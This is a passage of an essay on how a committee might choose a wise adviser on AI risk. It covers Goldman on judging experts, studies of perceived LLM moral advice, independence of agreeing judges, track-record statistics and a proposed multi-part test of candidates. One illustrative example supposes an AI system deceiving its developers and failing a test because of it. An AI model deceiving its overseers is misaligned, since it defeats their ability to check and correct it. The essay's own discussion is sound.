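The committee would learn more from people who have dealt with a candidate directly, especially those the candidate decided against. Doctors whose proposals Helen rejected have little reason to flatter her, so if they still describe her as fair and perceptive, they probably mean it. But they might be praising her tact rather than her decisions.

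### Arguments that seem wise

Goldman describes two ways to learn from an expert's argument. A listener may understand the argument well enough to see that its premises are true and support the conclusion. When the premises are technical, laypeople usually can't do this, but they can still watch two experts debate. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more about the subject.

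Goldman acknowledges that this evidence is easy to misread, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. An expert witness can earn a lot of money by sounding convincing, so a convincing manner is a poor sign of expertise in court. People who advise governments or appear on television have similar reasons to learn to sound convincing. Someone might also be able to recite every argument about the risks of AI, and say who first made each one, without being good at judging the risks themselves.

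Language models have made it much easier to produce advice that seems wise. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

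These ratings measure which advice readers preferred, and the study had no independent standard of success for checking whether that advice was better. The model's advice may have been better, and today's models are much more capable than GPT-4o. But the readers, like Socrates's questioner, had no way to check the answers they were judging.

Readers may also respond to something other than the substance of advice, such as its style. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them which came from GPT-4 and which from people. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments* reports that they rated the model's reasoning higher on almost every quality, including virtuousness. A reply to the study, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral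 Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style and notes that the human answers came from undergraduates.

Knowing the source of advice also affects whether people prefer it. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people who had seen that GPT-4 could give good ethical advice preferred its advice in 53.7 percent of dilemmas when they didn't know where it came from, and in 47 percent when they did.

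Some faults are hard to detect from a single answer. PsyPost describes research in which language models favored inaction more strongly than people do and, unlike people, had a systematic yes–no bias. A model with such a bias might give different advice to someone who asks "Should I report her?" and someone who asks "Should I keep quiet?", though each answer could seem wise by itself. Anyone who asked both questions could notice the inconsistency without knowing which answer was right, and could test a human adviser in the same way.

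### Agreement among judges

Goldman shows that the number of judges who agree about AI counts in favor of their view only if they reached it at least partly independently.

Suppose an engineer has an 80 percent chance of warning that a model is dangerous if it really is, and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. A committee with no view either way hears a warning. The odds that the model is dangerous are now 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 67 percent. What a second warning adds depends on where it came from:

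- If another equally reliable engineer tests the model separately and also gives a warning, the odds double to 4 to 1, or 80 percent.
- If the other engineer simply repeats whatever the first one says, the odds stay at 2 to 1.
- If the other engineer repeats 70 percent of the first one's warnings, whether or not they are correct, the odds also stay at 2 to 1.

Goldman compares people who repeat a leader's views to the followers of a guru. A hundred of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Someone who has heard the leader's reasons can still add evidence by looking for objections the leader missed and agreeing only after answering them.

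The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should assume experts are independent unless there is reason to think otherwise. Goldman replied that this is a poor starting assumption because people in the same field very often share influences. It would be especially poor for AI, where many people who publish estimates work at the same few companies or read the same forums. A movement can therefore appear to have broad expert support when most of its members rely on a few writers.

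Judges may also agree because they share an interest. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies might have chosen to study more promising drugs. But a committee should be cautious if nearly all the candidates who think AI is safe own shares in AI companies, or if nearly all those who think it is dangerous work for organizations that raise money by warning about it.

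### What a track record can show

Goldman thinks a track record may be a layperson's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer today. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Most people can't work out whether this is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly makes correct predictions of this kind probably knows something that other people don't.

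A single result usually reveals much less. Suppose one judge gives a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by a certain date and another gives 50 percent. The date passes and there has been no catastrophe. The first judge had given this outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second had given it 0.5, so the strength of the evidence for the first is

0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8

So the evidence favors the first judge by only 1.8 to 1. If the committee initially thought the two estimates were equally likely to be the right one, it should now give the first a probability of about 64 percent.

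Their Brier scores, 0.02 for the first judge and 0.5 for the second (lower is better), make the result look more decisive than it is. Even if the second judge was exactly right about the danger, there was a 50 percent chance that there would be no catastrophe. Six such independent results would raise the odds to about 34 to 1 in the first judge's favor, but people won't get to repeat the transition to advanced AI six times. If the catastrophe did happen, the evidence would favor the second judge by 5 to 1, but the committee might no longer be able to use it.

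Short-range questions are more useful because judges can answer many of them. Even so, it takes a lot of questions to tell a good judge from a slightly worse one. Suppose a simple rule gets 60 percent of yes-or-no questions right, and the committee wants to know whether a candidate is better than the rule. It wants a candidate who is no better to have only a 5 percent chance of passing, and a candidate who is right 70 percent of the time to have an 80 percent chance. The standard formula for the number of independent questions is

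*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 142

The figures 1.645 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5 percent and 80 percent requirements. To pass, the candidate would have to get about 95 of the roughly 140 questions right. A shorter test would be much less reliable. On 20 questions, a judge who is right 70 percent of the time would average 14 correct answers, but one who is right 60 percent of the time would get at least 14 about a quarter of the time.

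The committee should also consider how many people took the test. If 20 candidates who are no better than the rule each answer 140 questions, on average one of them will pass by chance.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but many questions about AI aren't, because they depend on how fast it is improving. If a judge's results on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, 142 questions provide only as much evidence as about nine independent ones, and adding more questions could never raise that above ten. The committee would therefore need to ask about many unrelated things, such as court rulings, chip exports and election results, as well as what AI can do.

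Forecasters can make their records look better by answering only easy questions, wording their predictions vaguely or publicizing only their successes. The committee can prevent this by setting the questions and keeping all the answers.

### Looking for comprehensive reflection

Swartwood replied to Jacobson that someone looking for a wise teacher needs either luck or an independent way to judge decisions. The committee has the same problem in looking for a wise adviser. Finding someone who is good at part of the task doesn't solve it. One friend may give excellent advice about kindness and another about money, but neither may know what to do when kindness would be ruinously expensive.

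To resolve the dilemma, Swartwood proposes judging people partly by how they decide. He suggests looking for people who have engaged in "comprehensive reflection", meaning they have scrutinized both their verdicts about what to do and how they reached them, and tried to make all of these fit together. Learners who can't talk to such people can study their decisions, try to predict what they will do next and work out why.

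Suppose Helen once refused to approve a drug trial because the patients were too ill to give proper consent. She might reflect on her verdict by asking whether she has approved other trials with equally ill patients. She might also reflect on how she reached it, by asking whether a newspaper scandal that week influenced her, or whether she had listened to any patients who wanted to take part. The committee could find out whether she had asked herself these questions even if its members disagreed about the trial.

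Bina and colleagues discuss a more detailed proposal by the philosophers Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu, who list six capacities of a reliable moral judge. These are reasoning logically, understanding moral concepts, knowing the relevant facts, being open to changing one's mind, understanding other people's situations and avoiding bias. Bina and colleagues think such capacities would be fairly easy to check for, since people can accept the list without first agreeing on a moral theory.

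Swartwood's proposal supports a more modest conclusion than the one he draws. He says we can find people whose guidance would benefit us, and concludes that we can accurately identify wise people. That claim about guidance is plausible, because someone who looks for their own mistakes will probably notice some of ours. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can reflect for years and still give the wrong weight to something important. His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with his later argument that we can't be confident a test measures practical wisdom unless it has clear success conditions.

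Swartwood acknowledges that reflective people continue to disagree. Amodei and Lifland disagree about a pause, though both have explained their views at length, discussed objections and said what they are unsure of. If they still disagreed after evidence had settled how hard it is to make AI safe, an onlooker who judged them only by how carefully they reflect could not choose between them.

People can also imitate the signs of reflection. A candidate who has read about comprehensive reflection can mention a possible bias, describe an opponent's view with sympathy and admit some uncertainty. A language model can do all this in seconds. The imitation is harder to keep up for years in front of people who keep records and ask unexpected questions.

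### What a practical test could look like

Given this difficulty, the committee could follow a dozen candidates for a year or two and collect four kinds of evidence before appointing an adviser, which would be a better test than a single interview.

Each candidate would write a recommendation on a real question, such as whether to make AI companies wait 60 days before using new models for research. They would work under supervision and before hearing one another's views, so that the committee could count any agreement as independent. They would list the probabilities they relied on, the aims they weighed and the strongest objection to their recommendation. A few weeks later, they would answer the same question with the wording reversed. People who hold the opposing view could judge whether each candidate had described it fairly.

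This would show whether a candidate had overlooked whole groups of people, as Marcus did, or had changed their advice because the question was worded differently. It would not show whether the candidate had weighed the aims correctly. The written reasons might also not be the real ones, since experts' explanations often don't match what they do.

The committee would score candidates' forecasts on at least 140 questions on varied subjects, with answers due within a year. Since AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, the committee could let candidates see a system's forecasts before giving their own. The scores would then show whether candidates know when to defer and when they have something to add, which matters more in an adviser than forecasting well without help. Helen might do well by changing very few of the system's numbers.

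Good scores would not show that a candidate's thirty-year forecasts are accurate or that the candidate has good aims. For example, Irene would probably score highest, though she cares only about her Anthropic shares.

People tend to think well of a decision that turned out well, even if it was reckless. To prevent this, the committee could give reviewers files on several of the candidate's past decisions, each containing only what the candidate knew at the time. The reviewers would assess each decision before learning what happened, so a candidate could get credit for a sensible decision that turned out badly.

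The reviewers would need good judgment themselves, so this part of the test still has Socrates's problem. The committee could reduce the risk of an echo chamber by letting rival political parties choose the reviewers. A candidate whom both sides rated highly would have something closer to a public license, although the method might favor people who had avoided controversial decisions. Whoever prepared the files could also influence the result by leaving things out. Good decisions about a hospital also might not indicate good judgment about AI.

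Candidates would say in advance what evidence would change their minds, and by how much. For example, a candidate who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain kind of AI system will deceive its developers might say that a deceptive system is three times as likely as an honest one to fail a particular test. If the system fails, the odds of deception should rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 percent. The committee could check whether the candidate's estimate rose to about 25 percent. A candidate who stayed at 10 percent or jumped to 90 would have to explain why.

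The committee would learn whether candidates respond to evidence in the way they said they would, but not whether "three times as likely" was a reasonable figure to begin with. Candidates could also look open-minded by naming only unimportant opinions they would happily give up, so the committee would have to choose the opinions.

Changes in a candidate's values would be much harder to assess. After a year of visiting AI companies, a candidate might care more about getting new medicines quickly and less about giving the public time to adapt. The committee would have a full record of the change but might not be able to tell whether the candidate had learned something from the people at those companies or just grown used to their point of view.
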